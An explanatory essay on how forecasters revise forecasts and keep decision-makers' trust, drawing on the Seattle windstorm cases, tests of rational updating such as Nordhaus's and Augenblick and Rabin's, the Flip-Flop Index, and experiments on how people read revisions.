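# Communicating forecast revisions to decision-makers without losing their trust

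## What a forecast revision is and why it can cost trust

A forecast revision is a change that a source makes to its own forecast of the same event or quantity. Weather services revise several times a day, central banks every few months, and people who forecast epidemics or the progress of artificial intelligence when new data come in. Revision is an ordinary part of forecasting, because forecasters ought to use relevant new information. But people who acted on the earlier forecast may read the change either as honesty or as a sign that the forecaster never knew much.

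On Wednesday 12 October 2016, forecasters issued their first warning of historic winds in western Washington State that Saturday, according to *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020). By late Friday the chance of an extreme event was clearly falling, but the forecasters did not immediately lower the public forecast. The storm then shrank and moved further out to sea. Saturday was windy but not extreme, and critics in the region and across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration. Burgeno and Joslyn, psychologists at the University of Washington, think the forecasters held the forecast steady to protect public trust and may have damaged that trust by doing so.

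Accounts from the time complicate this story. *A Deeper Look at Saturday's Storm* (Mass, 2016) puts the turning point on Thursday. Cliff Mass, an atmospheric scientist at the same university, had been among those warning of a historic storm. Computer runs on Tuesday and Wednesday gave it a central pressure of 955 hectopascals, as low as that of the region's Columbus Day storm of 1962. On Thursday nearly all the models switched to a much weaker and more compact storm. That morning the Seattle office of the National Weather Service published odds of 1 in 3 that the centre would cross the Washington coast and bring a memorable windstorm, and 2 in 3 that it would pass further out and leave Seattle with the kind of wind it gets a couple of times each season.

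So a revision went out two days ahead, but many people missed it. Mass recalls that some media kept promoting a Columbus Day storm while shoppers emptied store shelves. Larson (2016) credits Mass with updating a widely read blog as the storm approached, but adds in *Here's why it's so hard to predict the weather* that an alarm is very hard to take back. On Saturday afternoon KIRO 7 (2016), a Seattle television station, reported that King County had activated its Emergency Coordination Center. At about the same time, Mass (2016) was telling readers in *The Storm Reveals Itself* that the storm looked considerably weaker than forecast.

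The two versions are compatible, since a headline warning can stay in place while the odds in the detailed text fall. The motive is harder to establish, because Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, cite no forecaster who admitted to holding the forecast to stay consistent. They do note that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the Weather Service's parent agency, counts consistency as best practice, which puts pressure on forecasters to hold a forecast. The Seattle office worried about trust afterwards. In a statement quoted by Haglund (2016), in *Weather forecasters explain the mega-storm that wasn't*, it asked people not to "ignore future warnings or distrust our forecasts because of this event".

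A forecaster in this position can revise and look inconsistent, or keep the old forecast and leave people relying on one that is probably wrong. Forecasters who revise promptly may still be criticised. Roberts (2026), in *How Seattle's weather wonks sparked a Northwest tempest in a teapot*, describes a high-wind warning that the Weather Service issued for the same region on the evening of 23 December 2025, then downgraded and cancelled the next day. Critics accused the agency of overstating the danger. Bloggers who had doubted the warning from the start were also abused, one of them for being "very irresponsible". The agency's Reid Wolcott defended the warning as a "risk-management decision" that weighed the probability of high winds against the damage they would do. His defence is partly convincing, because a fairly small chance of severe damage can justify a warning, and the later cancellation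 does not show that the forecaster misjudged that chance.

### Changing a forecast and getting it wrong

Inconsistency is a difference between successive forecasts of the same thing, whatever the outcome. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023) give the example of a forecast of 2 inches of snow for next Saturday that later becomes 10 inches. Inaccuracy is a difference between the last forecast and the outcome, such as a final forecast of 6 inches when 4 inches fall.

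Inconsistency and inaccuracy can occur separately. Suppose Monday's forecast for Wednesday is 4 inches, Tuesday's is 6, and 6 inches fall. The forecasts were inconsistent, but the last one was accurate. If both forecasts are 6 inches and 4 fall, they were consistent but wrong. A forecaster who hesitates to update is in effect choosing between these two sequences. In two of the three experiments that Burgeno and Joslyn published in 2020, consistent but wrong forecasts clearly reduced trust more than inconsistent forecasts that ended up accurate.

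Disagreement between sources is not a forecast revision. Two days before Christmas Eve 2025, the European weather centre was already predicting weaker winds than the American agency later warned of, but this difference did not mean that either had revised its forecast. *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022) suggests why users might react differently to disagreement and revision. People can attribute differences between several sources to an uncertain situation, whereas a single source that changes its figure is inconsistent with itself.

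The size of a revision is a poor guide to how much it matters. Burgeno's example is a school district that closes at 6 inches of snow. If the forecast changes from 3 inches to 5, the schools stay open, but if it changes by the same amount from 4 to 6, they close and the district has to rearrange its buses.

### Single figures, distributions and conditions

A point forecast gives a single value or date, such as "4 inches of snow", without a range or probability. A probability distribution divides 100% among the possible outcomes, such as a 50% chance of less than 3 inches, 30% for 3 to 6 inches and 20% for more. After the 2016 storm, Mass told the technology news site GeekWire that forecasters should eventually publish something like this for wind, with a probability for each band of speeds at each location.

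The form of a forecast affects how a revision looks. Almost any new information will contradict a point forecast, so each update looks like a correction. The probabilities in a distribution can shift by a few percentage points while every listed outcome stays possible. Users who aren't given a range can still imagine one. A forecaster interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) warned that people given no statement of uncertainty make their own assumptions, sometimes harmful ones.

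A conditional forecast describes what will happen if a stated condition holds, such as "if the city does not salt the roads tonight, expect 20 accidents". If the city salts the roads and 5 accidents follow, the forecast may still have been good. A forecaster who gives a new number for a new condition is not revising the earlier forecast, but a reader who missed the "if" will see two contradictory figures.

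This was part of the problem in 2016. Mass told GeekWire that forecasters had been describing a worst case, the effects "if it did come in close", and that people had not grasped how much depended on the storm's track. That excuses only part of the failure, because Mass also conceded that the highest-resolution models had predicted a closer track than the storm took. The storm passed about 60 miles out, and gusts over Seattle mostly reached 30 to 40 miles an hour instead of the forecast 40 to 60.

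### The most likely date and the middle date

Forecasts of when something will happen can also mislead because people often confuse the modal date with the median date. The modal date is the single date or year the forecaster thinks most likely. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The two are the same if the distribution is symmetrical, but distributions for dates seldom are. An event that has not happened yet can come only a little sooner than expected, but it may come decades later or never.

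In this invented example, a forecaster estimates at the end of 2026 when a new railway line will open, then revises the estimate after bad news about funding. The figures are percentages.

| Year of opening | Old forecast | Old running total | New forecast | New running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 2028 | 16 | 24 | 12 | 17 |
| 2029 | 13 | 37 | 11 | 28 |
| 2030 | 10 | 47 | 9 | 37 |
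| 2031 | 8 | 55 | 8 | 45 |
| 2032 | 6 | 61 | 7 | 52 |
| Later, or never | 39 | 100 | 48 | 100 |

In the old forecast, the most likely single year is 2028, at 16%, but the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until 2031, so the median is three years later than the mode. These figures are consistent because even 2028 is unlikely, and much of the probability is spread thinly over the years after it.

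The revision moved the forecast's median from 2031 to 2032 and left the mode at 2028. A newspaper that printed the mode from the first forecast and the median from the second would report a delay of four years, from 2028 to 2032, even though the median moved by only one year.

Something similar happened to the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. According to its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers compared the group's old modal date for an AI milestone with newer figures based on medians, and so misstated how far its views had moved. The group took some of the blame because it had not presented its old medians or its new mode very prominently. When a forecaster publishes only one kind of date, readers may later compare it with a different kind.

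### Trust in the record, trust in the motives, and reliance

Researchers who study risk communication distinguish two kinds of trust in a source, which Earle (2010) describes in a review of the field, *Trust in Risk Management*. Calculative trust, which Earle also calls confidence, is based on the source's past behaviour or on constraints on its future behaviour. For a forecaster, that mostly means the quality and record of the forecasts. Relational trust is based on the relationship between the person and the source, especially the source's perceived motives and values.

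A revision can damage trust in a forecaster's competence or motives. After the Christmas Eve warning of 2025, Mass attacked the Weather Service's competence, complaining that its forecasts had fallen behind those of European and Canadian agencies. A user of the social network X attacked the motives of the people who had forecast the storm, calling them "grifters" who were chasing clicks. Better forecasts would in time address Mass's complaint, but they might do little for someone who believes that the forecaster exaggerates on purpose.

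Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, tested both kinds of trust together. They asked 152 students at University College London to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as rock climbing, mining and cycling. Each student saw advice from a government agency and a consumer organisation. One adviser's figures typically differed from the true risk by about 5% and the other's by about 20%. A short text presented each adviser as sharing the student's values or opposing them. The students learned the true risk after each estimate for the first 16 activities, but not for the last 16.

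Accuracy and shared values each raised trust, and the size of one effect did not depend on the other. The researchers had reason to expect that people would judge a poor record less harshly when they trusted the adviser's motives, but found no evidence of this. If this holds outside the laboratory, forecasters will lose just as much trust for being wrong even when people trust their motives. However, one experiment on students and mortality figures is weak evidence for such a general rule.

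The same study measured both how much people said they trusted a source and how much they relied on it, meaning that they acted on its forecast or let it shift their own estimate. On a scale where 0.5 meant equal trust in both advisers, the students' stated trust in the better adviser was 0.55 to 0.57 and their reliance was 0.58 to 0.61, so they relied on that adviser somewhat more than they said they did. Twyman and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may come from measurement, since they had 16 estimates for behaviour and only five ratings for stated trust. They still conclude that asking people whom they trust is a misleading way to find out whom they rely on.

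Outside the laboratory, the gap between trusting forecasts and using them can be much wider. A county emergency manager may think poorly of the weather service and still open the emergency centre, because ignoring a storm warning is too dangerous and no better forecast is available. A minister may praise a forecasting team and then base decisions on something other than its forecasts. Complaints after a revision are therefore weak evidence that anyone has stopped using the forecasts.

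### Decision-makers and the people in the experiments

Decision-makers here are people who commit money, staff or authority based on a forecast. They include ministers, officials, emergency managers, company executives, and funders such as foundations and research councils. Unlike a householder reading the weather page, they have often acted on the old forecast by the time the new one arrives, and they must justify the reversal to voters, a board or the press. Also unlike the public, they may be able to phone the forecaster and have staff who can read a probability distribution.

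Very little of the experimental evidence comes from such people. The three experiments that Burgeno and Joslyn published in 2020 used 692 psychology students with an average age of 19 or 20, and the 2023 experiment used another 419. The students played advisers to schools. They lost 2 points for closing a school and 6 for leaving it open in heavy snow. They rated how much they trusted the forecasts for making the decision, which measures calculative trust but not what they thought of the forecaster's motives.

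The order of events in the game matters more than the students' age, because each student saw Monday's forecast, then Tuesday's, and only then chose whether to close the school. No revision overturned a decision that a student had already made, and no student had to explain a reversal to angry parents. Officials probably find a revision hard to forgive when it forces them to reverse a decision and explain why, so the experiments may understate how much trust a late change can lose.

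Surveys of people who use forecasts at work are more relevant. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, reports that practitioners' trust depends on the forecaster's competence and credibility, on supporting material such as graphs and a rationale, on whether the forecast combines several methods or forecasters, and on the user's own knowledge of forecasting methods. But these are survey answers, and practitioners may be no better than the London students at reporting whose advice they actually follow.

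## How much a sound forecast should move

A forecast should change in response to news, but revising it with every headline mostly adds noise. Probability theory limits how a well-made series of forecasts can behave, and anyone who has kept the old figures can check whether a series stays within some of those limits. These checks can't show whether a particular forecast is right.

### Why the next revision should be unpredictable

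Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a dock strike this month at 30%. The union votes on Friday, and the forecaster thinks a yes and a no are equally likely. The chance of a strike would rise to 55% after a yes and fall to 5% after a no. Those two figures average 30%, so 30% is the right forecast today. If they averaged 40%, the forecaster would already have reason to believe 40% and should publish that now.

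A series is a martingale if, at every point, the average of the possible next values equals the present value. A Bayesian, who revises beliefs by the rules of probability, always produces forecasts that form a martingale. A single revision can be large, but the expected revision is zero, whatever the earlier revisions were. According to Burgeno and Joslyn, the forecasters in the 2016 windstorm kept the public warning in place after they knew that the odds had fallen. If so, they could predict the next revision to their published forecast.

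A sound forecaster can sometimes know which way the next revision will probably go, as Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. One of the essay's examples is a person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 42% and expects the next big model to be alarmingly capable. This person will revise upwards 80% of the time. The forecast is still consistent if the figure rises to 50% in those cases and falls to 10% in the rest, because the fall is less likely but much larger, and the probability-weighted average is 42%.

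The martingale property rules out a large expected change. Carlsmith points out that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. The property also limits repeated swings. A commenter on the essay worked out that a rise from 20% to 30% can be at most two-thirds likely, and the fall back to 20% at most seven-eighths likely. Ten of these round trips in a row therefore have less than a 0.5% chance of happening.

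### Nordhaus's test of successive revisions

The economist Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this property into a test that needs only the published forecasts. Take a series of forecasts of the same thing, such as the inflation rate for next December, published every month for two years. Work out each revision, then fit this equation:

revision this month = a + b × (revision last month) + error

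For a forecaster who uses all the available information, a and b should both be zero.

Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003), in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, explain why the revisions to a sound forecast are unpredictable. The last revision replaces the forecast with the true figure, so the error in any forecast equals the sum of the revisions still to come. If the forecaster uses everything known at the time, nothing known then can predict that error. Earlier information therefore cannot predict the last revision or the sum of the last two, so it cannot predict the second-last revision either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier revision. On a chart, a sound forecast approaches the outcome along a spiky path, and a smooth approach suggests that the forecaster was slow to use the news. Many readers of forecasts probably assume the opposite and see a smooth path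 as a sign of competence.

The sign of b is a first clue to whether a forecaster is reacting too little or too much to news. Suppose bad news in March justifies cutting a growth forecast from 2% to 1%. A forecaster who publishes 1.5% in March and 1% in April has made two cuts in response to one piece of news, so the March cut predicts the April cut and b is positive. Moving a published forecast only part of the way the evidence warrants is called forecast smoothing. A forecaster who overreacts might publish 0.5% in March and go back up to 1% in April, in which case the cut predicts a rise and b is negative.

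Nordhaus ran 51 such tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of them showed a positive correlation. Earlier, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 forecast adjustments from 1978 to 1982 and found that forecasters absorbed news slowly. They thought this pattern was consistent with a dislike of large, rapid changes.

Later results are more mixed. Franses, Chang and McAleer (2011), in *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions*, collected estimates of b from several studies, including these averages:

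| Forecaster | Quantity | Estimate of b |
|---|---|---|
| UK National Institute of Economic and Social Research | GDP | −0.41 |
| UK National Institute of Economic and Social Research | Inflation | −0.23 |
| US Department of Agriculture | Corn crop | 0.40 |
| US Department of Agriculture | Soybean crop | 0.21 |
| Individual forecasters, G7 countries | GDP | 0.09 |
| Individual forecasters, G7 countries | Inflation | −0.04 |
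| Average of a panel, 12 industrial countries | GDP | 0.31 |
| Average of a panel, 12 industrial countries | Inflation | 0.16 |

The last four rows all come from surveys by the company Consensus Economics. The individual forecasts showed hardly any smoothing, but the panel averages did. The countries and years differ, so the comparison is rough, but averaging alone could produce this pattern. If half the panel responds to a piece of news in March and the other half in April, the average moves in two steps even though each person moved only once. An official who follows a panel's average can therefore see a smoothed forecast even when no panel member smoothed their own.

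The sign of b does not identify the cause either. Franses and colleagues treat a published forecast as a model's output plus the forecaster's own judgement. A forecaster who relies entirely on judgement that varies at random from month to month will produce a b of −0.5. This reflects only noise that tends to cancel itself out, though it looks like overreaction to news. In their analysis, a positive b is most likely when a forecaster gives too little weight to this month's news and too much to last month's. They also suspect that many studies used faulty standard errors and so found significant correlations too often.

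A forecaster can pass the test and still be wrong. Bakhshi and colleagues applied it to monthly forecasts of seven year-end UK inflation figures, taken from a survey of about 70 fund managers. They found no clear evidence that the managers were using information badly, but the forecasts for six of the seven figures were systematically too high.

### The total movement of a probability

Nordhaus's test is about the direction of revisions, but for an event that either happens or doesn't, their expected total size can also be calculated exactly. The forecast starts at some probability p and ends at 1 if the event happens or 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster is sound, the squares of all the changes along the way add up to p(1 − p) on average.

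The proof takes only a few lines. Write q for the current forecast and r for the next one. The squared change is

(r − q)² = r² − 2qr + q²

By the martingale property, r is on average equal to q, so the middle term is on average −2q². The average squared change is therefore the average of r² − q², the increase in the square of the forecast. When these increases are added up over all the steps, every intermediate square appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves the average square of the final forecast minus p². The final forecast is 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and its average is p. The average squared changes therefore add up to p − p², or p(1 − p).

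If a sound forecast starts at 30%, its total movement (the sum of its squared changes) should average 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 by the time the matter is settled. A change of ten percentage points adds 0.1² = 0.01 to that total, so a forecaster who always moves in ten-point steps should make 21 of them on average. With five-point steps, the average is 84.

The result is the same if no news arrives until the end. The forecast then jumps once, up by 0.7 in 30% of cases and down by 0.3 in the other 70%. The squares are 0.49 and 0.09, and their weighted average is again 0.21.

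Twenty-one changes of ten points is probably far more than most users would tolerate. If a forecast goes from 30% to 40%, back to 30%, down to 20% and up to 30% again, the squares of those four changes add up to 0.04, less than a fifth of the movement to expect by the end. The four changes are no evidence that the forecaster is dithering, though a minister watching them may well think so.

A sound forecast can move much more or less than the average. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a small example. An observer forecasts the chance that two fair coins, tossed one after the other, will both land heads. The forecast starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to 0 and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, for a total of 5/16. The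 two cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75. The observer makes no mistake in either case, but the forecast moves five times as much in the second.

The limit depends on squaring the distances. Without squaring, they could add up to any total, because a sound forecast can move in a huge number of tiny steps.

### Augenblick and Rabin's test for excess movement

People often want to judge a forecast before the outcome is known. To allow for this, the two economists measure the uncertainty left in the forecast, which is again p(1 − p). It is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Over any period, a sound forecaster's movement should on average equal the reduction in uncertainty. A forecaster who keeps making big changes without becoming any surer is moving too much, while one who regularly becomes very sure after hardly moving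 is moving too little.

In their opening example, a person's estimate of the probability of a Republican election win goes from 35% to 54%, then 78%, then 44%. The squared changes add up to about 0.21, while uncertainty rises slightly, from 0.23 to 0.25. One such series could easily be bad luck, but a person who regularly produced such series would not be updating soundly.

Augenblick and Rabin apply the test by dividing total movement by total uncertainty reduction across many forecasts. A Bayesian would produce a ratio of 1 on average, and 1.2 means 20% too much movement. The ratio was 1.20 for 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and could update their probabilities whenever they liked. Random errors in reporting would have to be implausibly large to explain the excess movement. Some sources come close to 1. The ratio was 1.05 for prices on the betting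 exchange Betfair and 0.93 for a baseball website's automatic win probabilities.

People with little forecasting practice can be much further off. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make*, used the same test on a nationally representative survey of what people expected to earn, and found that average movement was 518% of the average reduction in uncertainty.

These results seem to conflict with Nordhaus's, since his forecasters moved too slowly and these moved too much. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers a possible explanation. In an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. The same forecaster could therefore revise too much in quiet weeks and too little when something important happens. But volunteers entering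 private estimates also have less reason to fear looking inconsistent than economists who publish under their own names, so I would not expect one explanation to cover both groups.

### Measuring flip-flops

A user with a decision to make may care less about the total movement than about reversals. Weather forecasters told Griffiths, Foley and colleagues (2018), whose *Flip-Flop Index* comes from the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, that they are reluctant to change a published forecast if they might have to change it back. The index, which the team published in full in 2019, measures this kind of instability. For n successive forecasts of the same thing:

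Flip-Flop Index = [sum of the absolute changes − (highest forecast − lowest forecast)] ÷ (n − 2)

A forecast's backtracking is the total distance it moved minus the difference between its highest and lowest values.

The *Flip-Flop Index* tutorial for scores, a software library for evaluating forecasts, has two invented series of temperature forecasts for the same day. Both start at 28 degrees a week ahead and end at 21 degrees the day before.

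| Days ahead | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift | 28 | 26 | 25 | 24 | 23 | 23 | 21 |
| Zigzag | 28 | 25 | 26 | 20 | 18 | 23 | 21 |

The changes in the steady series add up to 7 degrees, which equals its range, so its index is 0. The changes in the zigzag series add up to 3 + 1 + 6 + 2 + 5 + 2 = 19 degrees, and its range is 10. Dividing the difference of 9 by 5 gives an index of 1.8 degrees.

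Griffiths, Loveday and colleagues (2021), in *Circular Flip-Flop Index*, explain the index through users' decisions. For example, someone plans a picnic but will go to a museum instead if the chance of rain is 40% or more. If the forecast goes from 30% to 50% and then to 35%, this person changes plans twice. So does everyone whose threshold lies between 35% and 50%. That band is 15 points wide, so the index for these three forecasts is 15.

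The index does not use the outcome, so it cannot show whether a forecast was accurate. It also conflicts with Nordhaus's test, because the steady series in the table gets a perfect score even though each of its revisions is downwards or zero. A forecaster who regularly produced series like that would be smoothing. A weather service that made a low index its target could reach it by holding back new information.

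A forecast can be made steadier without becoming less accurate. Griffiths and colleagues compared the Bureau's manual wind-direction forecasts for southern Australia with an automated blend of weather models. For the last three days, the automated forecasts were steadier and slightly more accurate. The team's flip-flop index reached high values (above 30 degrees) only 0.5% of the time for the automated forecasts, against 2.5% for the manual ones. Stability also depends on the weather. Wind forecasts in northern Australia flip-flopped more in summer than in winter, which the team attributed to the climate rather than to a difference in skill.

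### Why a median date slips when nothing happens

Forecasts of dates need extra care because the median date moves later as time passes without the event. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster is sure a new vaccine will be approved within twenty years and thinks every date in that period is equally likely. The median date is the start of 2037. Five years later, the vaccine has still not been approved and there is no other news. The chances are now spread evenly from the start of 2032 to the start of 2047, so the new median is the middle of 2039. It has moved two and a half years later, although the forecaster made no mistake.

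This apparently predictable revision is consistent with the martingale property, which covers every possible outcome, including an early approval. The property also applies to averages and probabilities, but not in general to medians. The forecaster's average date also starts at 2037. There is a 1 in 20 chance of approval during 2027, which would bring the date to about 2027.5, and a 19 in 20 chance of no approval, which would push the average to 2037.5. Weighted by their probabilities, these dates average exactly 2037. Observers mostly see the slippage because the series of forecasts stops as soon as the event happens.

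How fast the median date slips depends on how the forecast spreads probability over time. If the event is equally likely at any time in a fixed period, the median slips half a year for each year that passes without it. If the event instead has a 5% chance of happening in each year that it has not yet happened, with no final date, the median is always about 13.5 years away and slips a full year every year. A forecast that has put an invention about thirteen years away for a decade may therefore have been sound throughout, even though it is easy to mock.

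When an event might never happen, the median forecast of its timing can disappear as the wait goes on. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a tourist at a bus stop at 11:30 at night. There is a 60% chance that the bus still runs, and if it does, it is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. The median arrival time is therefore 11:55. By 11:45, with no bus, the chance that it will come has dropped to 43%, so there is no longer a median arrival time. Yet the chance of a bus in the next five minutes has risen from 10% at 11:30 to 14%. A report that gave only the median would lead the tourist to walk, without showing that the bus had become more likely to come in the next five minutes.

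Anyone comparing an old median date with a new one should first work out how far waiting alone would have moved it. If a vaccine forecaster still gives 2037 in 2032, when waiting alone would have moved the date to 2039.5, something must have made the forecaster more optimistic. A newspaper would report no change because the date is the same.

The probability that the event will happen by a fixed date is a better quantity to track. It also changes as time passes without the event. For example, the chance of a vaccine by the start of 2037 is 50% in 2027 and falls to 33% by 2032 if there is still no vaccine. But the forecaster can publish that 33% in advance as the figure to expect if there is no other news, so anyone can later see how much of a change came from something other than the passage of time. The probability is also meaningful when the event may never happen, and it settles at 0 or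 100% by a known day, so the tests for total movement apply to it.

Limits on how much a sound forecast should move do not apply to dates without further information. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could come from a sound forecaster if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. A reader therefore needs to know how widely the forecaster spread the possible dates before calling a four-year jump too big. If the forecast is given as an average date, the squares of its changes should add up, on average, to the variance of the original forecast. For an event equally likely at any time over twenty years, that variance is about 33, the same total as 33 one-year changes.

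Some AI forecasters already treat time passing without a major advance as evidence. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* describes a method that starts from a rough guess at how hard it is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI as capable as people at nearly all mental work, and lowers the odds for each period in which nobody has built it. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) treats the lack of unusually fast progress in 2025 as a reason to lower the chance of fully automated AI research by 2028 and by 2033.

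### How little one series can show

Most people who judge a forecaster have seen only one or two series of revisions, which is seldom enough to show that the updating is unsound. For a sound forecast that starts at 50%, the total movement (the sum of the squared changes) averages 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin give a simple proof that an observer can reject sound updating with 95% confidence if the total exceeds 5. A more complicated proof lowers the cutoff to about 2.07, and their calculations suggest that the true cutoff is near 1.31. That is still more than five times the average, and equals 131 changes of ten percentage points each.

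Too little movement is even harder to prove from one series. Suppose a politician will win unless there is a gaffe before election day. Each day without a gaffe raises the chance of winning slightly, and if none comes, the forecast rises gradually to 100% with almost no total movement. A stubborn forecaster who ignored the news might publish much the same series.

Nordhaus's test has a similar weakness, since a short series contains few pairs of revisions. Bakhshi and colleagues note that a single late shock can also leave two years of forecasts wrong in the same direction, through no fault of the forecaster. In *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, Clements (1997) recommends combining the revisions from several events to make the test more powerful.

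Detecting moderate overreaction requires combining many series of forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who gave each new piece of evidence moderately too much weight. With 10 series per forecaster, the excess-movement test detected the fault 10% of the time, but it would also have wrongly flagged a sound forecaster 6% of the time. It detected the fault 23% of the time with 30 series and 62% with 100. A test of the correlation between successive revisions detected it only 14% of the time with 100 series.

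A habit of moving forecasts too much is detectable in a long enough record, though. Among the geopolitical forecasters, those whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half. The correlation was only 0.23 across all forecasters, but 0.71 among those who had made more forecasts than average.

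## What people infer when a forecaster changes a forecast

Suppose a water company's forecaster puts the chance of a summer hosepipe ban at 30% in March and raises it to 50% in April. A council leader who sees both figures might conclude that a dry month provided new evidence, that the March figure was careless, or that somebody pressured the forecaster. The leader might also conclude that the outcome is more uncertain than it seemed in March, or that the figure will keep rising and reach 70% by May.

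Several of these inferences can be true at once, but they call for different responses. A leader has reason to act on the 50% if it reflects new evidence, and to discount it if the forecaster was careless. A leader who expects the forecast to reach 70% next month may start preparing for a ban right away. Psychologists and economists have tested some of these inferences much better than others, mostly on students and online volunteers.

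### Consistency as a sign of skill

*Preferences for Consistency* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2011) reports an experiment at the University of Bonn that tested whether people take consistency as a sign of ability. In the experiment, 64 people looked at a text for a minute and then estimated how often the letter "e" appeared in it. They then did the same with a second text, which they knew contained the same number of e's (233). Another 32 participants acted as employers. Each had to choose one of two estimators for a similar third task, and earned more if that person did well. The employers knew only the gap between each candidate's two estimates.

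Three-quarters of the employers chose the candidate whose estimates were closer together. A candidate whose estimates differed by five or less had about a 70% chance of getting the job, compared with 22% for one whose estimates differed by more than 31.

The employers had some reason to choose this way. In a control group of 72 people who had no employer to impress, those with bigger gaps also made bigger errors. The correlation was 0.43, so the gap accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in accuracy. But candidates who knew that an employer would see the gap made their answers agree more closely. Their average gap was 17, against 54 in the control group, and the size of a candidate's gap had no detectable relationship with accuracy. The published version, *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017), concludes that consistency is associated with skill, and that people act consistently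 because others value it.

Their 2011 model explains why someone might stick to an answer they no longer believe. It has strong types, who know the right answer from the start, and weak types, who receive an unreliable clue before each of two choices. Let α be the share of strong types and β the value of a good reputation, on a scale where choosing correctly is worth 1. Let l be the probability that a weak type gives to the first choice after seeing a clue that contradicts it. The weak type will repeat the first choice if

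αβ ≥ 1 − 2l

If half the people are strong types and reputation matters as much as being right, αβ is 0.5. A weak type who now thinks the first answer has only a 30% chance of being right will still repeat it, because 1 − 0.6 is 0.4, which is less than 0.5. At 20%, the result is 0.6, which is more than 0.5, so the weak type switches. Concern for reputation could therefore be a motive for forecast smoothing, although the model has only two choices and so cannot represent a forecaster moving part of the way.

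The model depends on the assumption that the most able people never need to change their minds. That is reasonable for counting letters, where nothing happened between the two estimates to justify a different answer, but wrong for forecasting, because even the best forecaster starts out uncertain and has to revise the forecast as news arrives. A user who judged forecasters the way the Bonn employers judged their candidates would therefore prefer one who ignored the news.

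The employers' rule still has some merit when the user doesn't know what prompted a revision. Augenblick and Rabin found excess movement among volunteer forecasters, which suggests that ordinary people often revise more than the evidence warrants.

Wanting to look consistent can also distort how people use new information. In another of the Bonn experiments, 54 people estimated the number of peas in a bowl of 3,000. Before giving a final answer, they all learned that an earlier group's average guess was 2,615 and that such averages are often close to the truth. The 28 who had already written down a guess gave final answers further from that average than the 26 who had not. In *Information Processing and Commitment* (2018), Falk and Zimmermann report that writing down a first estimate substantially reduced the accuracy of people's final beliefs, which they attribute to an internal desire to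 be consistent. A minister who has repeated a forecast in public has made a similar commitment, and may resist a revision even if the forecaster handles it well.

### Expecting the change to continue

People also tend to read a revision as the start of a trend. Hohle and Teigen (2018) describe this trend effect in *When probabilities change*. When a revision raises or lowers the probability of an event, people expect later revisions to move it further in the same direction.

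Five earlier experiments on climate and natural hazards had shown the effect. In one of them, 62 students in Oslo read about a fictional climate scientist who gave a 70% chance of about 3°C of warming by 2100. Half the students learned that the scientist's previous figure was 60%, and half that it was 80%. The researchers then asked what probability the scientist would give in ten years. The average answer was 75.4% among students who had seen the figure rise and 62.2% among those who had seen it fall. The direction of the change explained a good deal of the variation in answers (partial eta squared, a measure of effect size, was 0.23).

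If a forecast is sound, the best guess is that it will not change further. Only 2% to 22% of participants expected this, depending on the experiment and the group.

The students' expectation may have been reasonable, because human forecasters often revise too slowly, so one revision does predict another in the same direction. To test this, the researchers told some of 243 American volunteers that a computer model had produced the forecasts. About 68% of those told about the model expected the trend to continue, compared with 73% of those who read about a human scientist, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

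The students also expected a stronger trend than real forecasters' smoothing would usually justify. In the panel forecasts of GDP that Franses and colleagues collected, a revision of 1 point predicted a further revision of 0.31 points in the same direction. The Oslo students expected a further 0.54 points for each point of a rise and 0.78 for each point of a fall. The comparison is crude because the fictional scientist's reports were thirteen years apart, while economists revise far more often.

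People may be confusing a change in the forecast with a change in what is being forecast. If the sea had actually risen from 20 to 40 centimetres, melting ice would be a good reason to expect it to rise further. The experiments could also exaggerate the effect, because people assume that an old forecast is included in a questionnaire for a reason. But news reports often print the old figure beside the new one too, which weakens this objection.

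The trend can matter as much to people as the level of risk. In another of the five experiments, volunteers imagined living in a city where the earthquake risk had risen from 20% to 35%, or one where it had fallen from 60% to 45%. Those who read about only one city were about equally worried whichever it was, although the risk was ten percentage points higher in the second. Those who saw the cities side by side were more worried by the higher risk, but most of them still expected each trend to continue.

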